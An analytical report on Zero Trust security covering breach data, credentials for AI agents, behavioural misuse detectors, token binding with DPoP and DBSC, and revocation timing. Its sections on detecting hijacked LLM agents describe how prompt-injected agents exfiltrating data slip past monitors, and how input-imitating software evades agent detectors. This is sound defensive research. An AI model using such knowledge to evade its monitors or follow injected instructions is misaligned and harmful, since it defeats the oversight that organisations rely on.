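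The 3% is probably an underestimate, because insiders who use their normal access are hard to detect. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with sensitive access who resigns or is dismissed, and reports that this simple control exposed many breaches in its data. Organisations that skip the review may never discover similar breaches.

The North Korean workers are a particularly hard case for Zero Trust because a login can confirm that the person who was hired has returned, but not that the person was hired under a real identity. The workers used stolen identities to pass job interviews, and accomplices ran rooms of laptops in the country where they claimed to be. The employer then gave each worker a valid account and often a managed device.

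Verizon gives a rough estimate that the workers used some 15,000 stolen identities, three to five each, which would mean 3,000 to 5,000 people. Most of the activity appeared to be aimed at collecting salaries, and some employers were surprised to learn that the impostors were among their best new recruits. Behavioural monitoring has little to detect when an impostor does the job well. According to Help Net Security, several impostors went undetected for more than a year. Checking identity more carefully during hiring would address the problem at its source.

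### How organisations credential agents

Data on AI agents' credentials are much weaker than data on breaches. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. At that ratio, the sample would include only about 190,000 human identities, so a few very large companies could have supplied most of the sample.

The ratio also covers far more than agents. Otsuka and colleagues include running programs and containers (packaged programs that a company can start and stop in seconds) in their definition of non-human identities. One agent may also run as thousands of copies at once, so the ratio could change enormously depending on whether an analyst counts the agent once or counts each copy. The ratio is decent evidence that companies have many machine accounts to manage, but not of how many agents they run.

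According to the same review, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues write that the remainder lend agents the credentials of human users, which would be about a third of organisations if the first two groups do not overlap.

Otsuka and colleagues give all three figures without saying how the companies were selected or what they were asked. Their review draws partly on market analyses and vendors' white papers, which often come from companies with a commercial interest in the result. A company that sells tools for managing machine accounts, for example, benefits if customers believe they have many such accounts and manage them badly. The figures could still be right, but they are better evidence that shared credentials are common than of exactly how common they are.

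An organisation that shares credentials in this way loses the benefits of giving each agent a separate identity. If five agents use the same key, a contextual trust algorithm also has to learn their combined behaviour, which makes a change in one of them harder to notice.

Some AI tools are outside the access system. Verizon found that 45% of employees use AI on their work devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15%. Among people who use AI on those devices, 67% use accounts that their employer does not control. At the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. These extensions can often read the pages a user opens, including internal ones, without a separate credential that the employer could cancel.

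Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45% as use of unapproved AI. The report counts approved and unapproved use together, so the press release overstates unapproved use.

The 2025 data show little sign that hijacked agents were a common cause of breaches. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that human and systemic failures still caused the vast majority of successful intrusions. But organisations whose agents use shared or borrowed credentials might have trouble recognising a hijacking, and both datasets end before 2026.

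### How far organisations have deployed Zero Trust

Gambo and Almulhem cite a Gartner survey in which more than half of companies worldwide had partly or fully implemented Zero Trust. A company that has put one application behind an access proxy and one that has rebuilt its whole network could both answer yes. They also cite a forecast that the market for Zero Trust products will grow from $31.63 billion in 2023 to $133 billion in 2032, or about 17% a year. The forecast measures expected spending, but a company can buy a policy engine without writing narrow rules for it.

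Inspections of actual settings are more informative than surveys, because they do not depend on what a security manager believes or wants to report. Verizon's partners supplied several datasets from such inspections. These datasets cover strong authentication and least privilege, which Zero Trust depends on, but do not test for Zero Trust as a whole.

In one dataset, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account without multifactor authentication on a cloud infrastructure service, compared with 14% on Snowflake. Verizon suspects that Snowflake customers learned from the 2024 thefts there. This is plausible, but Verizon gives no earlier figure for comparison.

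Organisations correct excessive permissions much more slowly than missing multifactor authentication. Verizon tracked both problems in the cloud systems of companies' suppliers. Half of the multifactor authentication faults were fixed within about a month, although roughly 32% remained. Fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

Verizon explains that a missing second authentication factor is easy to spot, but cloud services divide permissions so finely that it is hard to tell which ones are excessive. It calls well-informed decisions about least privilege almost impossible under normal time pressure. The problem will probably be worse for agents, whose needs are harder to predict.

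Excessive permissions can also combine. An account may be allowed to change a second account, which controls a server where administrators log in. Verizon reports on assessments that map these connections to find routes from an ordinary account to the most powerful ones. In 16% of organisations, an intruder with a low-level account would have had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator account or system. These results are calculated from recorded permissions rather than from live attacks, so they don't account for the possibility that somebody would notice the intruder.

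Verizon also examined 157 known techniques for stealing credentials or gaining higher privileges inside a system. Restricting permissions would help against about 65% of them, while installing software updates would help against about 10%. Attackers use some techniques far more than others, so restricting permissions would not necessarily stop 65% of attacks. The comparison still supports Zero Trust's priority on least privilege once an intruder is inside.

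### Whether Zero Trust reduces breaches

Verizon's and Mandiant's data cover only organisations that had already suffered an incident, so they cannot show whether organisations with Zero Trust suffer fewer breaches. Suppose that 60 of every 100 breached companies use Zero Trust. If 60% of all companies use it, it has made no visible difference. If 80% do, companies with Zero Trust suffer breaches at well under half the rate of other companies. The calculation requires a reliable count of how many companies overall use Zero Trust, and "partly or fully implemented" is too loose a definition to provide one.

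Even with a good count, a simple comparison could mislead, because companies with larger security budgets can afford both Zero Trust and many other controls. The table shows an invented example in which Zero Trust has no effect. Well-funded companies have a 5% chance of a breach each year and poorly funded ones a 15% chance, whether or not they use Zero Trust.

| | Breached, with Zero Trust | Breached, without Zero Trust |
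|---|---|---|
| Well-funded companies | 40 of 800 | 10 of 200 |
| Poorly funded companies | 30 of 200 | 120 of 800 |
| All companies | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

In this example, companies with Zero Trust appear to suffer about half as many breaches as those without it, but only because most of them are well funded. Comparing companies with similar budgets would remove the error. Real companies also differ in their staff, suppliers and how attractive they are to attackers, and researchers cannot measure all of these differences.

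Differences in detection can bias the comparison against Zero Trust. Zero Trust calls for more logging, so companies that adopt it may find breaches that others miss. If adopters detect 90% of their breaches and other companies detect half, adopters will report 1.8 times as many even when the true rates are equal. A company may also adopt Zero Trust because it has just had a breach, which would make its record look worse than average.

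Verizon accepts that its data can establish correlations at best, and leaves proof of causes to randomised trials. A large organisation could run one by moving its departments to Zero Trust in random order and comparing incidents during the rollout, but serious breaches are probably too rare for one organisation to learn much from them. Staged attacks would produce results faster. Red teams, which organisations hire to attack them, sometimes start with access to a machine inside the network, which is called "assume compromise". If they attacked departments with and without Zero Trust from the same starting point, they could compare how far they got and how soon anyone noticed. Verizon includes red-team exercises in its data but uses them to count the attackers' techniques, not to compare defences.

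## Experiments in detecting misuse from behaviour

After login, Zero Trust depends heavily on detectors that compare what a subject is doing with what it normally does. Researchers can test these detectors by planting attacks in a set of logs. Since they know where every attack is, they can count the ones a detector missed, which they can't do with incident reports or breach statistics.

### From a log to an alarm

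A behavioural detector turns the log into features, which are measurements such as how many records a clerk opens in an hour or which machines she connects to. It builds a baseline from the past activity of each user or of a peer group, such as a department. It then scores new activity by its distance from the baseline, and a score above a threshold triggers a response.

The choice of baseline can determine whether behaviour looks unusual. Suppose a personnel clerk opens 40 records in a day. If she averages 25 with a standard deviation of 3, her count is five standard deviations above her own baseline. If the clerks in her department average 35 with a standard deviation of 10, the same count is only half a standard deviation above theirs. A personal baseline picks up smaller changes, but a new clerk has no history to build one from. A personal baseline also treats anything she did during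 the learning period as normal, including any theft.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes several kinds of measurement. The simplest detect unusual volume or something new, such as a device or dataset the user has never accessed. Others summarise each hour of activity or learn the usual order of a user's actions. The paper goes too far in calling behavioural detection the only way to see an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. BeyondTrust's device rule stopped a thief who had a valid token, without any model of the administrator's habits.

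An organisation can respond to suspected misuse by alerting an analyst, requiring a fresh login, or blocking the session. A fresh login delays an honest user by only a few seconds, so the organisation can set a lower threshold for requiring one than for blocking the session, although an insider will pass the login check.

### Masqueraders on Unix

*Computer Intrusion* (Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2001) describes an early test of such detectors on real users. The researchers looked for masqueraders, people who use somebody else's account. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users, chose 50 as victims, and inserted stretches of the other 20 users' commands into the victims' records. For privacy they kept only command names, so a detector could tell that someone had opened a file but not which one.

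Each detector was trained on a victim's first 5,000 commands and then tested on the rest in blocks of 100. The investigators did not know which blocks contained masqueraders' commands. They compared six methods, and the simplest did about as well as any. It raised the anomaly score when a user typed a command that was new for that user, especially if few other people used it. This worked because almost half of the different commands in the training data were each used by only one person.

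| Method | False alarms | Missed masquerade blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rare commands | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Transitions from one command to the next | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Longer command sequences | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Data compression | 5.0% | 65.8% |
| Matching against past sequences | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| Predicting the next command | 2.7% | 58.9% |

The investigators set a target false alarm rate of 1% for the first four methods, and all four exceeded it. An organisation that sets a threshold using past data can expect the same problem. Once all the methods were adjusted to 1%, they caught between 15% and 30% of the masqueraders in the first block. After about ten blocks, or 1,000 commands, most had caught 40% to 50%.

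Schonlau and colleagues call their test a worst case, because the masqueraders were ordinary users doing ordinary work and a real intruder would probably do something stranger. But the test was easy in another respect, because none of the 20 masqueraders tried to imitate a victim, which the attackers Wagner and Soto describe would do.

False alarms often came in long runs for the same user, which weakens the case for waiting until an account has collected several flags. Updating the baseline also caused problems. The rare-command method was especially affected when it mistakenly learned an intruder's commands. The compression method learned only from data that had raised no alarm, and its threshold gradually fell until it began to flag normal variation as an intrusion.

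### Simulated insiders

Organisations rarely release logs of real insider cases, so many researchers use the CERT data, a series of artificial company logs from Carnegie Mellon University. They cover logins, e-mail, web traffic, file access and removable devices. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) describes two releases, one with 1,000 users, 70 of them malicious, and another with 2,000 users, 99 of them malicious.

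Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1% of honest staff. If 70 in every 1,000 users are malicious, 87% of the people it flags are guilty. At that rate, an agency with 400 clerks would have 28 criminals among them. If one in every 1,000 users is malicious, about 8% of the people it flags are guilty.

Simulated staff also behave more simply than real ones. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that the CERT data contain no social engineering, no gradual gathering of files before a theft, and none of the chat threads and project tickets common in modern companies. *Chimera* (2025) finds the timing of activity in the CERT logs fairly normal, but the content of the messages and files nearly meaningless. The simulated insiders follow a few scripted scenarios, each with a typical length and density of activity. A detector can therefore score well by learning these scripts,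 which a real insider won't follow.

Data from real people can also be artificial. *Chimera* compares CERT with TWOS, a dataset recorded from volunteers in a competition, who were active throughout the night.

Some of the overstatement comes from how researchers run the test. If they split a log into training and test data at random, the detector learns from events that happened after some of those it is tested on. If they choose the threshold using the test results, it will fit the test data better than it fits later data. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes both errors in a related field, where detectors trace the connections between programs and files on a machine.

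Recent results on the CERT data are mixed. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) compares its own system with one based on a general-purpose text model. The text model raised only 0.42 false alarms a day, but it found almost no insiders. Its F1 score, which combines the share of insiders found with the share of alerts that are right, was 0.031 out of 1. The paper's own system scored about 22 times higher, or roughly 0.7. The paper describes the test data as coming from a real company, but the CERT data does not.

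*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) cautions that the five insiders in one CERT release cannot support broad claims. Models that judged behaviour alone were better at identifying the days on which an insider did harm. But the features an explanation named as suspicious depended on whom the insider was compared with. An analyst who reads "unusual file access" beside an alert would therefore need to know whose files and habits set the standard.

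### Hopper: a test on a company's own logins

Lateral movement follows a more definite pattern than insider theft, because the intruder has to log in to one machine after another. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector built on this pattern. It was tested on 15 months of logins between machines inside Dropbox, a total of 784 million logins by 634 accounts on 2,327 machines. Removing routine automated events, such as print jobs, left about 3.5 million.

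An alert for every login in those logs that took a route not seen recently would have overwhelmed the security team with more than 24,000 alerts. Most of these logins were harmless, such as those of an on-call engineer visiting an unfamiliar server or an employee returning from a long holiday.

An intruder who takes over an employee's laptop usually wants to reach a machine that the employee cannot access, and so has to obtain another person's credentials. Hopper, a detector built by Ho and colleagues, therefore looks for a chain of logins that switches to another user's credentials and then reaches a machine the original user doesn't normally access.

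The log doesn't record such chains, so Hopper has to infer them. Suppose an intruder uses Alice's account to move from her laptop to a server, finds Bob's credentials there, and uses them to enter a second server. The last log entry shows only Bob's account connecting from the first server to the second.

1. Hopper looks for logins that reached the first server in the previous 24 hours, the longest a remote session could last at Dropbox.
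2. If only Alice had logged in there, somebody who started from her laptop must have switched to Bob's account. Hopper raises an alert if the chain reaches a machine that Alice has not used in the past 30 days.
3. If Bob had logged in there too, the last step could be his own work. Hopper then scores the chain by how rare its logins are, and by how seldom any chain has linked its first and last machines. It alerts only on the most suspicious of these chains, about five a day in the main test.

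Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in its logs, so Ho and colleagues added 326 synthetic attacks. The logs also contained one exercise in which Dropbox's red team stole an administrator's credentials and reached a server that manages everyone else's credentials. Their detector, Hopper, caught 309 of these 327 attacks (94.5%), with about nine false alerts a day. It ranked the red team's route as the most suspicious that day. The best earlier detector produced almost eight times as many false alerts when catching the same number of attacks.

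Errors in the company's records of who owned which machine caused nine of the 18 misses. In the other nine, every step followed a route that a legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days. Catching those nine would have more than doubled the number of uncertain alerts, to 11 a day.

Hopper misses much more when an intruder stays within one user's normal access, because it is designed to discard any chain in which every login uses the original user's own credentials. It therefore never flags a thief on the personnel officer's laptop who copies the staff database through her account, or an officer who copies it herself. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that intruders may not need to switch credentials at a company where many people have broad access, and they advise such companies to fix their permissions before investing in detection.

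Their simulation supports that advice. They started attacks from the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees, and for 37 of them, narrow permissions meant that every route to a high-value server included at least one rare login. The 94.5% figure is probably optimistic for other organisations, because it comes from one company that worked hard on least privilege and from attacks simulated by the detector's own designers.

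### Typing, pointer movement and programs that act like people

Continuous authentication checks whether the person at the keyboard is still the one who logged in. Throughout the session, the system measures the delay between keystrokes, how long the user holds each key, and how the pointer moves, and compares these measurements with a stored profile. It can err by rejecting the legitimate user or accepting an impostor.

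Even a low false rejection rate becomes a nuisance when checks are frequent. A check that runs once a minute and wrongly rejects 1% of the time would interrupt an honest clerk about five times in an eight-hour day. Reducing that to once a month would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000.

Error rates are available for an easier problem, telling a person from a program. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which an AI agent used a web browser, then tested them on classifiers trained to tell people from conventional bots. One neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, and two other models did so for 34.5% and 30.0%. A fourth detected every agent session, but it relied on features that Choudhary and colleagues consider coincidental.

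Once the classifiers had "agent" as a third category, they caught all the agents, even when the agents replayed recordings of real cursor movements. The software that drives the browser doesn't produce the stream of small signals that a physical mouse does, so the classifiers were detecting that software rather than the agents' reasoning. The perfect score may also partly reflect a difference in tasks, since the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, while the agents filled in forms and read pages.

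*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving seven browsing agents and 56 students the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated people from agents, and the agents from one another, almost perfectly. Some agents pasted whole passages at once. Three that typed key by key left 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far less than any person did. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

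These results may not last, because *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that software which imitates human input can defeat Wang and colleagues' classifier. Two clerks also differ from each other much less than a clerk differs from a program, so near-perfect scores at telling people from programs are weak evidence of how well a system would detect one clerk using another's session.

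Even a perfect check of typing and pointer movement would miss an insider, malicious software running in the background on the officer's laptop, and a thief who sends a stolen token directly to a program's API. A hijacked agent may not use a keyboard, which would leave no typing to check.

### What an access system can observe about an agent

Agents don't provide much of the evidence that access systems use to assess people. Microsoft warns in its guidance for Entra, its identity service, that agents usually present no second factor, managed device or location. Their behaviour also varies more than that of ordinary applications, because a new instruction can change it. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to type key by key instead of pasting, one of the seven did so, and its typing profile changed completely.

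An agent that acts under its user's identity shares the user's behavioural baseline, which must then be wide enough to cover both a clerk who opens 25 records a day and an agent that opens 300 in a minute. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell them apart afterwards. In one of its tests, an agent and an ordinary script ran the same commands with the same pattern of connections and differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a detector that used behaviour alone had to flag both or neither.

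Entra gives each agent an identity of its own, learns its normal activity and marks it as risky when something looks wrong. Microsoft lists six signals. Three of them come from the agent's own behaviour:

- it tries to reach resources it doesn't usually use;
- it signs in more often than usual;
- it fails to open something it has no permission for.

The other three use outside information. The agent may have signed in for a user whom Entra has already flagged as risky, an administrator may have confirmed that the agent is compromised, or its activity may match an attack pattern known to Microsoft.

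The behavioural signals are much better suited to detecting a thief who has stolen an agent's token and is testing what it opens than an agent that follows an instruction in a CV. If the agent already reads salaries and sends e-mail for its work, it visits no new resource, signs in no more often than usual and makes no failed access attempts. All six detections are also "offline", meaning Entra calculates them after the sign-in rather than during it, so the agent could send the e-mail before the risk level changes.

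A risk level also has no effect until an administrator disables the agent or sets a policy that blocks it. Microsoft warns that without such a policy, Entra can record an agent as high-risk and keep issuing it tokens.

### Telling hijacked agents from normal ones

A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so researchers have trained detectors on records of tool calls. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. They then built several detectors and tested them on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial agent runs in areas such as e-mail and banking.

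One detector combined the tools an agent used with general features such as the number of calls. Given a random pair of runs, one hijacked and one harmless, it ranked the hijacked one as more suspicious 88% of the time. Even so, most of its alerts would be false if 20 in every 1,000 sessions were hijacked. It would raise 203 alerts, of which only about 15 would be correct. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that resembled attacks, so an organisation whose legitimate work often resembles attacks would get even more false alerts.

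Another detector read the full text of each run and was almost perfect, because it had learned many small accidents of how a language model had generated the data. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless runs in its training data but in only 5% of the hijacked ones. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, neither this detector nor any other trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. The CERT data has the same weakness, but here its effect was measured.

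Tools missing from the training data caused similar problems. When about half of an agent's tool calls went to such tools, the combined detector did no better than one that ignored tool names. When all of the calls did, the combined detector flagged 66% of harmless runs instead of 19%. An agency that connects its agents to a new payroll system could therefore get many false alerts within a week. Some of the remaining signal also came from something an attacker can influence.

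Meta's AlignmentCheck held up better on the second benchmark. It uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, which an access log doesn't contain, and it has no baseline. But even on that benchmark, with an openly available model, only about 10% of its alerts would be true if 2% of sessions were hijacked. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift.

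Other results are also discouraging. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. In tests of a monitoring system called AEGIS, a per-agent analytics baseline missed all four attacks. Abbasi and colleagues judged only finished sessions and did not let the attacker adapt, so a live detector facing an adaptive attacker would have a harder task.

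### The same detectors when attacks are rare

The table applies the base-rate calculation to the published error rates. Its last column assumes that one in 1,000 command blocks or agent sessions is malicious, which may still be higher than the real rate in most organisations.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | True alerts in the original test | True alerts at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
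| Schonlau and colleagues, rare commands | 39% | 1.4% | 58% | 2.7% |
| Schonlau and colleagues, command transitions | 69% | 6.7% | 34% | 1.0% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, tools and general features | 77% | 19.2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, order of tool calls | 68% | 4.5% | 94% | 1.5% |

In laboratory tests, all four detectors found a real difference between legitimate and malicious behaviour, but their alerts would be nearly worthless on their own because attacks are rare in real use. The detector with the highest share of correct alerts in its original test reached 94% largely because half of the test cases were attacks.

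One analyst could clear Hopper's nine false alerts a day in under an hour, at five minutes each, but almost all of its alerts are false too. If there were one real attack a year, there would be about 3,300 false alerts for each true one, whereas Axelsson thought a security officer could tolerate at most half of all alerts being false. Ho and colleagues counted an attack as detected if Hopper raised an alert, and did not test whether a tired analyst would recognise the attack.

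Hopper keeps the workload down mostly by examining very few events. Its false alarm rate is about 1 in 830 among the logins that remained after filtering, and about 1 in 200,000 among all logins in the log. The second rate is lower than the 1 in 100,000 needed in Axelsson's example. Ho and colleagues could discard so many logins because they knew what lateral movement requires. A detector for the officer's agent could similarly examine only sessions in which the agent reads a stranger's text and then sends salary data outside the agency. But if the agent also writes job offers, much of its legitimate work will fit that pattern.

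## Tests of controls that bind, shorten or revoke a session

An organisation can limit the use of a copied token without having to infer the theft from behaviour. It can require each sender to prove that it holds a secret the thief could not copy, shorten the token's lifetime, or cancel the token.

### What phishing-resistant login leaves open

Phishing-resistant login uses a key pair. The officer's laptop or security key holds the private key, and the website stores the matching public key. At login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device uses the private key to sign both the challenge and the address of the site shown in the browser. The site verifies the signature with the public key, which cannot be used to create one. A signature made for a fake website covers the fake site's address, so the real site rejects it.

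After login, the browser no longer uses the private key. Instead, the site issues a token, often as a session cookie, which is a small file that the browser sends with every later request. Anyone who copies a bearer token can use it, however strong the login was. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) describes how malicious software usually reads the cookies from the browser's files or memory and sends them to an attacker, who can open the accounts without a password or sell the cookies. Okta accepted the token copied from BeyondTrust's administrator even though the administrator had used a phishing-resistant login.

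The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the main standards for such logins, has published a white paper on this gap. *DBSC/DPOP as Complementary Technologies to FIDO Authentication* (Weeden and Ho, 2025) presents two session-binding methods as additions to strong login.

### Proof of possession, step by step

The more general of the two is DPoP, a 2023 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines it for OAuth tokens, the kind that thieves took from Salesloft Drift. If the personnel database used DPoP, a session would run as follows.

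1. The officer's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key, ideally in storage that does not allow copying.
2. It asks the authorisation server for an access token and attaches a proof. This is a short signed message that contains the public key, the type and address of the request, the time and a unique identifier.
3. The server verifies the signature and issues a token bound to that public key.
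4. For each request to the database, the software signs a new proof. This one also contains a hash of the token, a short code computed from it that would differ for any other token.
5. The database's server verifies the signature, then confirms that the key is the one bound to the token, that the hash matches, that the type and address fit the request, and that the proof is recent. It refuses the request if any of these checks fails.

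A thief who has only the token cannot sign a new proof. Stealing a proof as well helps little, because each proof works only briefly and for one type of request to one address, and the server can reject a proof whose identifier it has already seen. Binding also protects against a dishonest or compromised service that receives a token and tries to use it elsewhere.

A DPoP proof does not cover the content of the request, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to prevent tampering. Fett and colleagues describe how malicious code running inside a web application can sign proofs dated in the future, then send them to the attacker with the token. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a fresh random value from the server.

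The case for DPoP is based on protocol analysis rather than on counts of attempted attacks. Without the private key, a thief cannot produce a valid signature. This protection requires the server to make every check, and a careless implementation could fail as Microsoft's token checks did against Storm-0558.

### Certificates and browser sessions

An older method binds the token to a certificate that the client presents when it opens the encrypted connection. It suits programs on servers and laptops that an organisation manages, and Google similarly pairs a token with a device certificate. Fett and colleagues explain that the method works badly for applications that run in a web browser, because users find browsers' handling of such certificates awkward.

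With Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), Chrome creates a key pair for the session and protects it with the Trusted Platform Module, a security component in the computer, according to Rubery in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. The website issues a short-lived cookie. When it expires, Chrome must prove that it still holds the private key before the site issues another, according to VPNCentral's *Google starts rolling out device-bound Chrome sessions*. A thief on another machine can use a copied cookie until it expires but cannot renew it.

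| Method | When the client proves it holds the key | What a copied token or cookie is worth elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate-bound token | When it opens a connection | Nothing without the key |
| DPoP | At every request | Nothing without the key or a usable proof |
| DBSC | At every renewal of the cookie | Access until the cookie expires |

DBSC has recently moved from trials to general use. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) announced on 9 April that it was publicly available in Chrome on Windows, with macOS to follow. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) reported on 28 May that it was on by default in Chrome on Windows for users of Google Workspace, the company's office software. Other websites must add support themselves, so an employee can have a bound session for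 e-mail and an ordinary cookie for the payroll provider in the same browser.

Google tested DBSC for about a year before the release. CyberInsider reports that Okta took part and that Google measured a fall in successful session hijacking at services that used DBSC. VPNCentral reports that Google called the fall "significant". Neither outlet gives a figure for it.

The claim is plausible because the mechanism makes a copied cookie mostly useless. But Google assessed its own product, and thieves may have switched to unprotected sessions. In that case, theft from protected sessions would fall by more than theft overall. Google could test this by first turning DBSC on for a random half of eligible accounts, then comparing hijackings between the two halves and tracking the total.

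### NIST's limits on tokens and keys

NIST and CISA published the final version of their guidance on tokens, Interagency Report 8587, on 15 September 2026. It is voluntary for both agencies and companies. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that access and identity tokens should last no more than an hour, and that enforcement points must reject expired ones. Every token must name its audience, the service it is for, and services must reject any token that doesn't name one. Organisations must also keep tokens out of their logs, which leaves fewer places for a thief to find one.

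Several rules address forged tokens rather than copied ones. High-impact systems should replace their signing keys at least every 90 days, and other systems within a year. A key from outside a federally authorised environment must not sign tokens inside one. Either rule would have stopped Storm-0558 from using an old consumer key to access government mailboxes.

The draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), had recommended a stricter limit of 30 days before replacing any key that a cloud provider used for several government customers. Nearly 250 public comments shaped the final text.

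The draft generally recommends an hour, but an organisation can adjust this according to its other controls, such as proof of possession or registered devices. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that DBSC "can be used to extend session times". This is reasonable for copied cookies, which a thief cannot renew. But a longer session also gives more time to an intruder working on the officer's own laptop.

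The final guidance covers signed tokens used by AI agents, but Mascellino reports that it excludes the wider risks of giving agents access. NIST and CISA are still writing guidelines for those risks, according to the same report. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, adds that systems without signed tokens are outside the guidance's main scope. This probably leaves out many agents, because they often use shared API keys.

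### How a warning ends a live session

Expiry limits how long a stolen session lasts, even if nobody notices the theft. Continuous access evaluation is meant to end the session sooner, when something changes, but the service that detects the change is often not the one running the session. For example, an agency's login provider may detect that the officer's account is compromised, while a separate company hosts the personnel database.

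The OpenID Foundation, another standards body, publishes the Shared Signals Framework for passing on such warnings. Suppose the officer reports her laptop stolen. An administrator revokes her sessions at the login provider, which sends a signed message to each application subscribed to its warnings. The message identifies the officer or her session and the type of event. The personnel application verifies the signature, finds the session and closes it, so the next request from the laptop leads to a login page. Other events include a changed password or a device that no longer meets the agency's security rules, and a device management service can send the device warning itself.

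None of this works unless the application acts on the message. Many services accept a signed token after checking the signature, without confirming with the issuer that the token is still valid. This makes them fast and reliable, but an issuer that cancels a token cannot directly stop them from accepting it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore concede that immediate revocation everywhere is not always possible. They recommend short-lived access tokens combined with refresh tokens, which software exchanges for new access tokens. An issuer can then refuse the next exchange even if it cannot withdraw the current access token.

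There is little public evidence on how well the signals work in practice. The draft gives no measured delay between a warning and the end of a session, and NIST asked reviewers for adoption rates of products that use these newer standards. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write only that the value of shared signals depends on which signals partners send and how promptly and accurately they send them.

Wes (2026) suggests a useful measure in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*: the time from the command to revoke access until the last important system refuses requests. An administrator's screen may report success at once while an application keeps its own session open. Wes writes for a company that sells security research, but any organisation can make this measurement by revoking a test account's access and continuing to send requests from a session that was already open.

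### The exposure from one stolen token

If a thief copies a 60-minute token at a random moment before it expires, the time left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes, so the thief has 30 minutes on average to use it.

Now suppose the organisation revokes the token five minutes after the theft, and every service obeys at once. In one case out of 12 the token had less than five minutes left anyway, and the thief gets 2.5 minutes on average. In the other 11 the thief gets the full five. The overall average is

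(1/12 × 2.5) + (11/12 × 5) ≈ 4.8 minutes.

If a token lasts T minutes and is equally likely to be stolen at any point in that time, a revocation that takes effect d minutes after the theft leaves the thief an average of d − d²/(2T) minutes of use when d ≤ T. If the revocation takes effect later than that, the average is T/2.

| Revocation takes effect | 5-minute token | 60-minute token | 8-hour token |
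|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes after theft | 2.5 min | 4.8 min | 5.0 min |
| 15 minutes after theft | 2.5 min | 13.1 min | 14.8 min |
| 60 minutes after theft | 2.5 min | 30 min | 56 min |
| Never | 2.5 min | 30 min | 240 min |

An unrevoked five-minute token exposes less than a one-hour token revoked within five minutes. However, it must be renewed about 96 times in an eight-hour day instead of eight, and an outage at the login provider would interrupt work within minutes.

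Revocation helps only if someone notices the theft. Galluzzo and Regenscheid likewise write that it has to operate together with the detection of compromise. If an organisation catches one theft in ten within five minutes and misses the rest, the average time a thief can use a stolen one-hour token falls only from 30 minutes to 27.5. If the organisation took as long as Mandiant's median dwell time to notice the theft, the token would have expired two weeks before it was revoked.

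These averages also make the defense look stronger than it is. Malicious software on the officer's laptop can wait for a new token and copy it immediately, which gives the thief the full hour. Even a few minutes may be enough. About 95% of one-hour tokens stolen at a random time would have at least three minutes left, roughly the time the Drift intruder needed for the export at Cloudflare.

### Refresh tokens

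A thief who can use a stolen refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens. If the refresh token lasts 14 days and is stolen at a random moment, the thief has seven days on average, 336 times the half-hour average for a one-hour access token. The last access token can add up to another hour. Some services issue a new refresh token at each exchange, and then the thief's access may have no fixed end.

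Fast revocation is also less complete when the stolen token is a refresh token. If the organisation cancels it five minutes after the theft, the thief could have exchanged it just beforehand for a one-hour access token. If the database accepts that access token without consulting the issuer, access continues until 65 minutes after the theft. Slow revocation is much more valuable for refresh tokens than for access tokens. Cancelling a 14-day refresh token after one day reduces the thief's average access from seven days to about one, whereas a one-hour access token would already have expired.

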